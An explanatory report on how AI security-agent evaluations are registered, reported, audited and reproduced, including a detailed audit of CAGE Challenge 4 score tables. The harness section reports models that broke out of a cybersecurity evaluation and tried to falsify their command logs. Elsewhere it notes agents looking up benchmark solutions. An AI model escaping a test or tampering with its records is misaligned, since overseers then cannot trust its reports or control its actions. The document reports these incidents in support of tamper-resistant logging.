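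PRML, which its developer describes on the funding site Manifund, is a small open-source project that packages hash commitments for AI evaluations. Before a run, the evaluator fills in nine fields, and the software hashes the file and obtains an independent time stamp. Another program checks the record afterwards and returns "PASS", "FAIL" or "TAMPERED". The developer claims only that this proves the evaluator set the pass mark before the run. PRML can't yet link a plan to evidence from the run it describes, and adding that link is the largest item in a proposed $30,000 budget.

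PRML had no outside funding and no completed paid pilot at the end of August 2026, according to its developer. The developer is encouraged by draft NIST guidance that likens fixing criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration. But an assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already fix criteria in advance, so demand for a separate tool may be small. The developer also moved a self-imposed deadline for outside adoption from 1 December 2026 to 1 February 2027 and broadened what would count as adoption. A dated correction on the fundraising page explains both changes.

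### Registering before the model exists

Researchers can address private trial runs by registering their plan before anyone outside the developer can use the model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol for this to reduce p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant. Researchers first use current models to settle the prompt, settings and analysis. They register these with a rule for which future models are eligible, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the prompt on that model.

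Thomas and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon tested the idea on two labelling tasks unrelated to security. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The right answer was almost certainly "no" for all of them. In the other, models decided which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time.

The study used 20 models from four providers and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. A configuration counted as hacked if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diaries. The study then checked whether the same configuration also reached the threshold on the next model released.

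| Task | Hacked results | Failed to carry over to the next model | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

The totals include a test registered on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model after that date was Grok 4.20, and 6 of the 7 configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

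The food-diary figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A model guessing at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. In the published results, 140 of the 184 usable food-diary scores, or 76%, are below 53%. A hacked configuration therefore failed on the next model about as often as any configuration did. This supports the protocol, since success on the earlier model gave no advantage. But it also suggests that many of the "hacks" were luck, and rerunning them on new diaries with the same model might have exposed that just as well. Thomas and colleagues note that a score would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the food-diary scores did.

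Their registered test also contains a small deviation, because the seven hacked configurations come from GPT-5.4, which was not a registered pilot model. A footnote discloses this and states that it does not affect the confirmatory analysis, although the count of seven depends on it. The results for GPT-5.3 Chat, released two days earlier, include five hacked configurations, none of which carried over to Grok 4.20. The conclusion therefore holds with either model, and readers can check this in the full public results.

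Waiting for a newer model would not by itself give the same protection. On four of the six models released after the registration, at least one configuration crossed a threshold, so a researcher free to search could still have found one. The protocol also doesn't prevent a researcher from registering rival plans. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes plans public after an embargo, but these measures help only if someone looks for the plans the researcher didn't mention.

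The protocol benefits from how quickly models change, though critics of registration might object that this speed makes a plan outdated. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model.

In security, the protocol suits claims about a harness or a prompt, such as "Alder beats Birch on the next eligible model". It can't show which of two existing models is better. The registration would also need a rule for a new model that refuses most hacking tasks, as some models in the second section did. Public benchmark tasks would predate the new model, so it may have learned their solutions in training. That would help both harnesses, but it could push both scores close to 100% and hide a real difference between them.

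### Evidence that registration changes results

The best-known figures come from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial register, opened in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before that year, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the 25 published later.

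The drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but registration may not have caused all of it. Other changes happened at about the same time, and comparing earlier with later trials can't separate their effects from those of registration. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations and found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed, and that industry funding was unrelated to whether a trial found a benefit.

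Results from psychology are mixed. Vaccaro cites research in which registered studies reported smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. But one of the papers she cites, *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2024), found neither difference between 193 registered studies and 193 similar unregistered ones. The registered studies did tend to have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance the sample size they needed.

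Nobody can yet make the same comparison for security benchmarks, because almost no evaluators register their plans. Even with more registrations, simple counts could mislead, since careful evaluators are probably more likely to register. A fairer test would randomly assign evaluators to register or not, give them the same agents and tasks, and compare the gaps they report with the results of a large independent rerun.

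## Reporting standards for agent evaluations

Almost nobody pre-registers comparisons of security agents, so readers usually have to judge them from the finished report. Since 2025, government bodies and researchers have published several lists of what a report on an AI evaluation should contain. Most of these lists cover language models in general, so anyone comparing security agents has to combine and adapt them.

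### Who issued the standards

NIST released AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary guidance for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. Its three groups of practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March and asked readers which practices were already established and which were still emerging.

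A comment from Princeton University, *NIST benchmark reliability*, urges NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective alongside accuracy. For example, someone who needs an agent to work every time would care most about how many challenges Codex solved in both passes of the XBOW study.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The Network consists of government institutes from nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, and from the European Union. UK AISI describes the document as the Network's first best-practice guidance. It builds on NIST's draft and still cites the initial version of that draft. It is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks.

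Agent evaluations fall outside the document's scope, although the Network notes that its practices apply to many of them. The document refers readers to other texts, including NIST's draft and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for harness design and sandboxing. According to UK AISI's account of an earlier Network meeting, members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but had not settled on the best way to do it. That may be why the document leaves agent evaluations out.

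ISED, Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* for a series of posts by Network members. The department asks all evaluators, including developers, to disclose at least five things: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model or system and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most of the evaluation reports its researchers examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had.

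*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for the model reports, or system cards, that developers publish with new models. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and provide a three-page template. A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for the rest. The total can mislead, because a report could lose only one point for omitting an essential fact, such as which model the developer tested.

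The 2025 version of STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks. A cyber version would need items for the harness, network access and budget. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025, partly to learn which recommendations developers might find hard to follow.

Researchers have also sought expert agreement on evaluation standards. The literature review in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) fed into a Delphi study on these standards, a method in which experts usually rate proposals over several rounds. Expert agreement shows which practices experts would accept, but not which ones make comparisons more accurate. In its methods section, *Evaluation Cards* also warns that the review may under-represent newer ideas because it relies on highly cited work.

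None of these texts is binding. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice puts more pressure on the companies that sign it. The Network notes that the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but these aims are broad enough that a company could meet them with very different reports. Standards also have no effect on evaluations that stay private. Industry participants in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of benchmark developers, said they rely heavily on internal evaluations that companies rarely share.

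### What the standards require

The table compares the Network's document and ISED's guidance with a proposed specification for harnesses. The specification has a narrower purpose because it leaves the benchmark's results to other documents.

| Item | Network | ISED | Harness specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, provider, prompts, sampling settings, safeguards and code version | Model or system version, prompts and any setting that could affect the results | Exact harness release, the model in each role, eight components and the actual settings at the start of the run |
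| Budget | Reasoning effort, with token counts as part of the metadata | No separate item | Time and resource limits |
| Attempts | Number of trials per task and the method of combining them | Whether the test represents a single try or many | The harness's retry rules, but not the number of benchmark attempts |
| Grader | Scoring method, and a check of any model judge against people | Scoring method or code, the judge's prompt and version, and the extent of human checking | The harness's own checks, but not the benchmark's grader |
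| Uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations | No item |
| Logs | Full logs of the agent and the judge, kept by the evaluator | No separate item | Records of the start, changes and end of each run |
| Exclusions | Discarded settings and the reasons, with no rule for dropped tasks | No separate item | No item |
| Deviations | Changes to prompts and settings, faults and repairs | No separate item | Changes to the configuration during a run |
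| Corrections after publication | Version numbers for evaluations, with no procedure for correcting results | No item | New records for new releases, with no procedure for correcting results |

The Network's glossary calls preregistration best practice, but the document's steps don't include depositing a time-stamped plan. The glossary also defines preregistration as an approval process completed before work starts on the model, which an organisation could carry out in private. An evaluator who wants outsiders to be able to check the plan also needs a procedure like PREP-Eval.

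The Network's advice on tuning is hard to follow on a small security benchmark. As a rule of thumb, it suggests trying out prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks and reporting results only on the rest. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, such as Cybench, that leaves 8 to 12. With 12 tasks, one agent would have to solve at least six that the other missed, even if it missed none that the other solved, for McNemar's exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. Evaluators can avoid the problem by tuning on tasks from outside the benchmark.

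To detect a faulty connection to a model, the Network also advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it could also introduce bias. If evaluators look for errors only when their scores disagree with the developer's, their published scores will tend to agree with the developer's. They can limit this bias by doing the check on practice tasks, as the Network recommends, and by reporting any repairs that result.

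ISED explains uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% interval runs from about 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 may be no better. Checking whether two intervals overlap is a cautious first step, but it can miss real differences when both agents attempt the same tasks. For example, if a second agent solves the same 83 tasks and eight more, its score is 91 and its interval runs from about 84% to 95%, which overlaps with the first. But McNemar's exact test, which uses only the eight tasks where the agents' results differ, gives a p-value of 0.008. A report should therefore include an interval or test for the difference between the agents' scores.

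None of these three texts covers what to do when a published result turns out to be wrong. According to *Between Rigor and Reality*, the wider field has no established norms for when and how to revise, supplement or retire a benchmark. The Network recommends version numbers with three parts, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes with a major redesign, the second with an addition or adjustment, and the third with a bug fix. Under this scheme, repairing a grader could change only the third part even if it lowered scores as much as CVE-Bench's repairs did, so a small change in the version number doesn't guarantee that old and new scores are comparable.

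### Recording the harness

The specification in the table comes from *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, by Gertler, Novelli and Floridi of Yale University. They divide a harness into eight components: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, the sandbox, permissions, checks on the output, and the runtime that handles retries and time limits. They include a component only if it recurs across systems, has its own mechanism or way of failing, and could plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost.

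An agent's sandbox and its permissions need separate entries in a report. The sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and the permissions determine what it may do there without asking. An agent can delete files without approval while staying inside an intact sandbox, and it can escape from a weak sandbox despite strict approval rules. If a report describes only a "security layer", readers can't tell which of these failures was possible.

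The complete record has 15 mandatory fields. Twelve describe a release of the harness: its name, its exact version, the model used in each role, the eight components, and the parts that may change. The other three cover each run's starting configuration, every material change during the run, and the final configuration and outcome. The entry for a change includes the old and new values, who requested and authorised the change, how long it lasted, and any reversal.

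Records of individual runs matter because some agents can now edit their own tools and instructions while they work. Gertler and colleagues filled in an example for Claude Code from its public documentation. They concluded that the agent produces none of the three run records in the proposed form, although an investigator could partly reconstruct the changes from its logs.

An agent that can change its settings may also be able to interfere with the record of its actions. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained such passages, all of them small. The investigators found attempts to alter earlier entries but did not establish that any had succeeded.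 Evaluators therefore need to store logs where the agent can't write to them and compare them with independent observations of what happened.

The specification is still a proposal, and its evidence comes mainly from coding agents. Companies may consider some of the details trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues expect pressure to come from leaderboards and large buyers, which could refuse systems that lack a record. They also discuss two related formats. HarnessCard describes a harness once, at publication. Rollout cards preserve evaluation records and include a log of changes with old and new values. The same log format would also suit corrections to published verdicts.

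Shared software can produce part of the record automatically. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* is an open-source package for building security evaluations. A task author writes two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for its infrastructure, and can create variants with different prompts or tools. If the author publishes the files, others can see exactly how two variants differ. The package also encourages authors to verify that each task is solvable. It runs on Inspect, a general platform that handles errors and logs results in a standard way.

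Even good software can't log facts it has no access to, such as a model provider's unannounced changes. Researchers may also have to add the account's vetting status by hand, as Kassianik and colleagues did.

Standard records would also help explain why two teams get different scores. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from supposedly identical evaluations often differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found conflicting scores for the same Llama model on the same exam questions. After a long investigation, they traced the difference to the use of different evaluation software.

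### Recomputing, replaying and rerunning

A checker needs the verdict for every attempt, a list of exclusions and the analysis code to recompute the statistics of a comparison. The checker doesn't need the model, so this remains possible after the provider has withdrawn it. Recomputing can reveal arithmetic mistakes or an unsuitable statistical test, and it lets other analysts try a better method. For example, NIST analysed results from 22 language models with generalised linear mixed models, which can separate a language model's ability from the difficulty of each question. In many cases, this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But any mistakes in the verdicts will carry over into the recomputed statistics.

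A checker can test the verdicts by replaying the logs. This means either giving the saved output to a grader again, or repeating the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment and grading the result, as Chen did with the shop database. Replaying requires complete logs, the grader and a copy of the original environment, but the tested model need not still be available. If the grader is a hosted language model, however, it may also have changed or disappeared. The grader's logs, which the Network tells evaluators to keep, at least let a person read what it received and how it answered.

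Only a rerun can show whether the agent would succeed again, and it requires the whole original configuration, including the same provider and account status. If the provider has changed the model without changing its name, a different score could come from the new model, from chance or from an error in the original test. Chance alone can have a large effect, as Pi's two passes in the XBOW study showed. The Network also warns that providers sometimes serve a degraded version of a model because of compression or software faults.

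Evaluators can prepare for later reruns by including an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and saving a copy. If the open model scores about the same in a rerun but the hosted model's score has changed a lot, a change in the environment or grader is an unlikely explanation. If the provider has withdrawn the hosted model, it can't be rerun, and the original logs and verdicts are the only evidence left. Evaluators can't test the original claim by substituting a newer model with a similar name.

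### Publishing evidence without publishing exploits

Authors can nearly always publish the data others need to recompute the statistics, because a table of passes and failures under neutral task numbers reveals no exploit. Full transcripts are harder to publish, since a transcript of a successful attack gives away the solution to the task and may contain code that works against real systems.

Publishing an agent's transcripts can expose a working exploit and the solution to a benchmark task. The exploit becomes less dangerous as the owners of vulnerable systems install the patch, but the solution can spoil the task for as long as anyone uses the benchmark, because later models may learn it in training. Transcripts from an invented hacking challenge often carry only the risk of spoiling the task.

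ISED recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers who have to fix the problems. Authors have three main ways to apply this to transcripts.

The first is redaction, which removes the exploit code and the steps of the solution but keeps other details, such as the timing and cost of each step. For a private set of tasks, ISED suggests describing how the authors made and checked it, and perhaps adding artificial examples. Redaction takes a lot of work, since the invented comparison of Alder and Birch in the previous section would produce 624 transcripts. It also prevents outsiders from replaying the attack and may remove the passages that show whether a pass was genuine. CAISI searched transcripts and found that agents had looked up Cybench solutions, but a redactor removing solutions might have deleted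 that evidence. Authors can publish a hash of each complete log, so that a reviewer who later receives the log can confirm that nobody has altered it.

Delaying the release of logs avoids most of that work. Authors can wait until a patch is widely installed, or until they retire the benchmark if the main concern is spoiled tasks. In the meantime, people repeat a claim they can't fully check. Since new models appear every few weeks, the compared systems may be obsolete or unavailable by the time the logs come out. A reviewer could still replay the logs but might not be able to rerun the evaluation.

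Giving outside reviewers access allows a complete check before publication, but everyone else has to trust the reviewers' skill and independence, and AI companies often limit the reviewers' access, information and time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists AEF-1, an attempt to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose eight founding members include METR and the research organisation RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions. Readers also need to know who paid the reviewers, what they saw and whether the developer could block or edit their report.

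Benchmark owners face a similar choice about whether to publish their tasks. ISED suggests withholding some to help detect contamination, because a model that does much better on the public tasks than on comparable private ones has probably learned the public ones. But developers can use published tasks to generate similar training material, so ISED thinks that only withholding a large share would greatly reduce contamination. How large a share is still debated. Withholding half of a 40-task benchmark would leave outsiders with only 20 tasks for their own comparisons.

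An independent body can go further and keep all the tasks secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary NIST programme, AITE, that tests submitted models on blind data. NIST cautioned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every task as a prompt. To keep the tasks secret, the organisers would need either an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep the prompts or a copy of the model to run on their own machines.

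Secret tasks are also harder to correct. OpenZeppelin could challenge four of EVMbench's vulnerabilities only because it could read the entries and the contracts. Outsiders can't find similar mistakes in a secret benchmark unless its owner arranges for them to review it.

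## What published comparisons state and leave out

Three audits from 2026 measured how much of this information appears in published evaluations. One examined five tables on a single security benchmark and reran some of the systems in them. The other two counted missing details across thousands of evaluations in many fields but did not rerun any systems.

### Five tables on one benchmark

In CAGE Challenge 4, the simulated military network described in the first section, the score closest to zero wins. Later researchers usually compare their work with two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, because only their developers released both code and trained checkpoints. Two teams in the competition scored better than both. KEEP came fifth of 14 with −193.68, and none of the four teams above it released anything others could run. H-MARL Expert came out after the competition, and its reported score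 of −129.53 would have placed third.

Rice and colleagues reran both defenders and also read the final leaderboard and every table from 2026 that compared a new defender or attacker with either defender. This gave them five comparisons, counting each paper's tables as one. Apart from the leaderboard, the comparisons come from papers on Trident (a framework for attacking learned defenders), ACDZero (a defender that searches ahead through possible moves) and HC-MARL (a team of defenders organised in levels), and from Shaikh and colleagues' study of attackers built on language models.

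For each table, Rice and colleagues checked four things that readers need before they can compare two scores:

- Artifact: which checkpoint and which version of the code produced the score.
- Seed and spread: how the authors sampled the defender's actions, how many episodes they ran, and how much the results varied.
- Criterion and scenario: what the authors scored, by what rule, and on which network.
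- Adversary: which simulated attacker the defender faced.

None of the five tables states all four.

| Table | Artifact | Seed and spread | Criterion and scenario | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | No checkpoints named | One mean per entry, no seeds | One script, which adds up the rewards that each entry's own software returns | Standard attacker, named in the challenge's instructions but not on the page |
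| Trident | KEEP retrained, with conflicting records of how | Spread across 3 runs of 500 episodes | Stated | Several, stated |
| ACDZero | KEEP's score copied from the leaderboard | Mean and spread over 100 episodes | Precision given without a full definition | Standard attacker, stated |
| HC-MARL | Code available only on request | Mean and spread over 10 test runs | Seven agents on a scenario for five | Standard attacker, stated |
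| Shaikh and colleagues | H-MARL checkpoint not named | 200 episodes, no spread or seeds | Stated, apart from one unclear condition | Six configurations, stated |

Some of the gaps in these papers come from the challenge's software. Its evaluation script doesn't record the reward at each step or which machines the attacker controls, so authors could not report measures that depend on this data. But they could have stated which checkpoint, seed and attacker they used without any extra software.

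### A weaker variant and two extra agents

HC-MARL reports scores of −131.6 for its two-level system and −146.2 for its three-level system, compared with −181.62 for H-MARL and −150.03 for ACDZero. The two-level system's 50-point lead over H-MARL depends on which H-MARL defender is used. The −181.62 belongs to H-MARL Meta, a variant that also learns its top-level controller, while the H-MARL paper's headline result is −129.53 for H-MARL Expert. The two-level system trails Expert by about 2 points, and the three-level system trails it by about 17. A 2-point difference is well within the noise of a 100-episode average, so these scores don't show whether the two-level system or Expert is better.

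Both H-MARL figures are genuine, and HC-MARL may report Meta for a good reason, such as comparing one learned controller with another. Readers can judge that only if they know which variant the row contains and that a stronger one exists.

The number of agents also differs. HC-MARL has seven bottom-level defenders, one for each part of the network, but the benchmark's scenario has five. HC-MARL's score therefore comes from a different scenario than the scores beside it, and Rice and colleagues did not measure how much the two extra agents help.

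HC-MARL reports an informative test of one component, an action mask that restricts the defenders' choices according to signs of an intrusion. Without the mask, the three-level system scored −388.5, which is 242 points worse than with it and far behind every baseline. The mask therefore accounts for the system's whole lead over the baselines in the paper's table. The hierarchy's contribution beyond the mask is unknown.

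CAGE 4 deducts one point whenever a defender orders a Restore, which wipes a machine and reinstalls it from a clean copy. HC-MARL's table of actions shows about 230 Restores per episode, which alone would bring the score well below the reported −146.2. Either HC-MARL's reward omits this penalty, or the runs behind the score used far fewer Restores than the runs in the table.

### A baseline copied from the leaderboard

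The ACDZero paper gives KEEP a score of −193.68, exactly the figure on the leaderboard. Copying a published baseline can be reasonable, and the paper says its evaluation followed the official procedure with the same attacker. But the standard deviation reported beside the copied mean, 21.07, is hard to explain, because Rice and colleagues measured standard deviations between 49.40 and 83.33 in four sets of 100 episodes. The row for ACDZero without its search has the same mean and standard deviation as the KEEP row. Perhaps ACDZero without its search is simply KEEP and the two rows are one measurement, but the paper doesn't discuss the match.

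The same table gives a "recovery precision", the share of a defender's recovery actions that were correct, of 61% for KEEP and 71% for ACDZero, but it doesn't define a correct action. Rice and colleagues scored KEEP's Restores by two definitions. KEEP scored 45.6% when a Restore counted as correct only if the attacker controlled the machine, and 71.6% when it counted as correct if the defender had seen an alert about the machine since last cleaning it. Changing the definition moved KEEP's score by 26 points, more than the 10-point gap between the two defenders in the table.

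Trident states that it retrained KEEP instead of copying its score. The retrained KEEP scored −202.34, within the range that Rice and colleagues found for the original checkpoint. However, the KEEP checkpoint in Trident's repository records a larger network and different training settings than the paper reports, and the repository doesn't state whether this checkpoint produced the published score.

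The ± symbol also means different things in different tables. Trident's ±1.42 for KEEP is the standard deviation of three averages, each over 500 episodes, while other tables use ± for the spread between single episodes. If single episodes have a standard deviation of 63 points, averages over 500 episodes have a standard deviation of about 63/√500, or 2.8 points. A reader who assumed both figures measured the same thing would think Trident's results were far more consistent than the others.

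### Why one unseeded average misleads

KEEP gives each possible action a probability and draws one at random, so it can respond differently to the same situation. Setting a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, makes these draws repeatable. The challenge's evaluation script sets a seed for the simulated network but not for the defender, so the same command can produce a different score each time.

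Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 network seeds, changing only the seed for KEEP's own random draws. The averages were −183.51, −187.32, −196.09 and −198.44. The best and worst differed by 14.9 points.

They then separated the variation between episodes into two parts. When KEEP repeated the same episode with different draws, its score had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. Differences in difficulty between episodes had a standard deviation of only 21.03. Since variances add, the share of the variance that comes from KEEP's own draws is:

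59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 0.889, or 88.9%

The 95% interval for the share is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few episodes vary greatly. Without the five most variable episodes, the share is 72.0%. Even so, testing two defenders on identical episodes offers little protection, because it removes only the variation due to difficulty.

A single average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. That is precise enough to separate KEEP from H-MARL Expert, which are about 51 points apart in the audit's matched runs, but not to separate first place from second if the leading entries vary as much as KEEP does. The leaderboard for CAGE 2, an earlier challenge in the series, listed a 95% interval and the seed with its results, so organisers can provide this information.

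Evaluators can remove the randomness by making KEEP always choose its most probable action, but the defender then scores −552.22 instead of −187.32. A report therefore has to state how KEEP chose its actions as well as the seed.

Claims about a training method need several training runs too. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training software and trained KEEP from scratch with three seeds. After training, the three versions averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. The released checkpoint's score is therefore weak evidence of the score another team would get by retraining KEEP.

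### The five-item checklist

Rice and colleagues propose five disclosures for anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score:

1. Artifact: give the checkpoint's hash and size and the code revision, and state whether it is the released checkpoint or a retrained one.
2. Sampling and spread: give the sampling mode, the seeds for the network and the defender, and the number of episodes, and explain what the reported spread measures.
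3. Criterion and scenario: state what you scored, by what rule and on which scenario. For a precision, define a correct action.
4. Adversary: name the attacker, and limit every claim in the table to it.
5. Counting: state whether the action counts are orders given or actions completed, and where they come from. Give the number of Restores ordered and completed per episode, and state whether every agent's actions went through the part of the simulator that charges for them.

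The three tables that rank defenders use only the standard attacker, but a defender's score can depend on the attacker. H-MARL Expert scored −136.43 against the standard attacker in the audit's own runs, and −842.76 against one that Rice and colleagues designed to do more damage.

The fifth item is there because actions in CAGE 4 take time. A Restore lasts five steps. If a defender gets a new order while it is still busy, the simulator discards the order without an error message, but still deducts a point if the order was a Restore. The challenge's reward tables don't list this deduction. KEEP orders 77.46 Restores per episode and H-MARL Expert orders 37.20, so the deduction accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between these two main defenders.

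### The audit's own errors and limits

Rice and colleagues reported an error in their own scoring. Their program first measured KEEP's precision by checking whether the attacker controlled a machine after the Restore had finished. By then the machine was clean, so every successful Restore counted as a mistake, and precision was measured at less than 1%. Checking the machine one step earlier raised the measured precision to 45.6%.

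They also abandoned three conclusions from their first month of work, when their software was sending orders to busy defenders. In one experiment, a scripted supervisor ordered Restores during attacks by the more damaging attacker. The supervisor seemed to recover 48.7% of the extra losses for KEEP but only 14.0% for H-MARL Expert, which suggested that H-MARL's design was harder to direct. When the supervisor waited until each defender was free, the shares became 67.3% and 58.7%, so most of the apparent difference had come from discarded orders.

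The audit covers one benchmark, two learned defenders and five tables, so it can't show how common these problems are elsewhere. Rice and colleagues are also slightly inconsistent about Trident, writing in one place that Trident identifies its H-MARL weights as the released ones, and in another that Trident doesn't state whether its table used those weights.

Before publishing, Rice and colleagues did not ask the authors about several of the discrepancies, including ACDZero's unusually small spread, HC-MARL's Restore counts and Trident's training settings. A short reply might resolve any of them, so for now they are open questions and not proof that anyone made a mistake.

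### Frontier Lag

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is a much larger audit that measures how often authors leave out settings. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the OpenAlex research database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They kept 18,574 of the 112,303 candidates, those that tested a named model on an applied task. The audit focuses on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, so it has no separate results for security. They first posted it in May 2026, and the figures below come from the September version.

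The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read every title and abstract, as well as the full text of the 4,766 papers available in machine-readable form, about a quarter of the total.

| Detail | Share of full texts that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that offer it | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
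| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.18% |

Only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on, compared with 21.2% of full texts. The abstract figure was the audit's registered measure, but the full-text figure is a fairer measure of what authors disclose because abstracts are short. The share of full texts reporting every applicable setting rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

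Many authors don't identify the model either. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the audit records the best model tested as GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of those papers name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others refer only to "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. The audit's registered rule treats an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, so some papers may have tested newer models than the audit records.

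Most papers don't say when they tested their models, which affects the audit's main result, how far the tested models lagged behind the best available ones. Where a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. They found a median lag of 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of model capability. Assuming no delay between testing and publication gives 14.84 points, and assuming a year's delay gives 3.83. In the 746 papers with a usable stated date and model score, the median lag was 3.52 points.

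Gringras and Salahshoor registered their plan on OSF, and they report several deviations from it:

- They replaced the registered reading model, GPT-5.4 mini, with DeepSeek V4 Flash because of cost and coverage.
- They left two planned variables, the authors' type of affiliation and the type of publication, out of one statistical model.
- They did not repeat the analysis with only affordable models as the comparison, because they lacked past prices.
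- They dropped a planned comparison within papers because each paper had only one label for its conclusion, so there was nothing to compare.

Replacing the reading model matters most because every result depends on its output. The researchers checked the new model against other language models and against labels from two human coders. They also reported that they had expected papers with negative conclusions to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference.

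The paper states that the plan was registered before the preprint was posted, but this doesn't establish that it was registered before the researchers saw results. The paper also estimates that the search behind its sample found only about 60% of the relevant papers since 2023 in two large topic areas.

Reporting can be better in selective journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model version, 50.9% gave the date, and 49.1% gave the exact prompt. Only 15.1% addressed randomness in the model's answers, and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access.

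### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* introduces a public platform that gathers benchmark results from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributors, and shows which details are missing. The platform combines descriptions of benchmarks, settings from individual runs, and facts about models. For each result, it shows whether the basic settings are present, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources agree.

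The platform covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Its developers grouped the results by model, benchmark and measure, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum output length from 95.6%. For agents, the platform also checks for an evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and both were missing every time. In 180 cases where the model's developer and an outside party had reported results, the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the model developers' records contained none.

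These figures describe the platform's records, which may be less complete than the original reports. For example, a developer might give the temperature in a long PDF that the software never read. The same limitation applies to the figures on benchmark documentation. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the required information, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. But the platform had detailed descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median probably reflects a benchmark without one.

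The share of benchmarks with a link to a pre-registration was 0.0%. One link among the 635 benchmarks would have appeared as 0.2%, so none had one. Researchers may still have registered evaluations on some of them. The platform's developers left commitments made before a run to registration systems, and they don't explain how anyone would fill in the field. A registration also usually covers one study, such as a comparison of two agents, so a researcher may not think to add it to a benchmark's record. The empty field is consistent with other signs that registration is rare, but it can't measure how rare.

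Outside checks were also uncommon. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation.

### Which omissions recur

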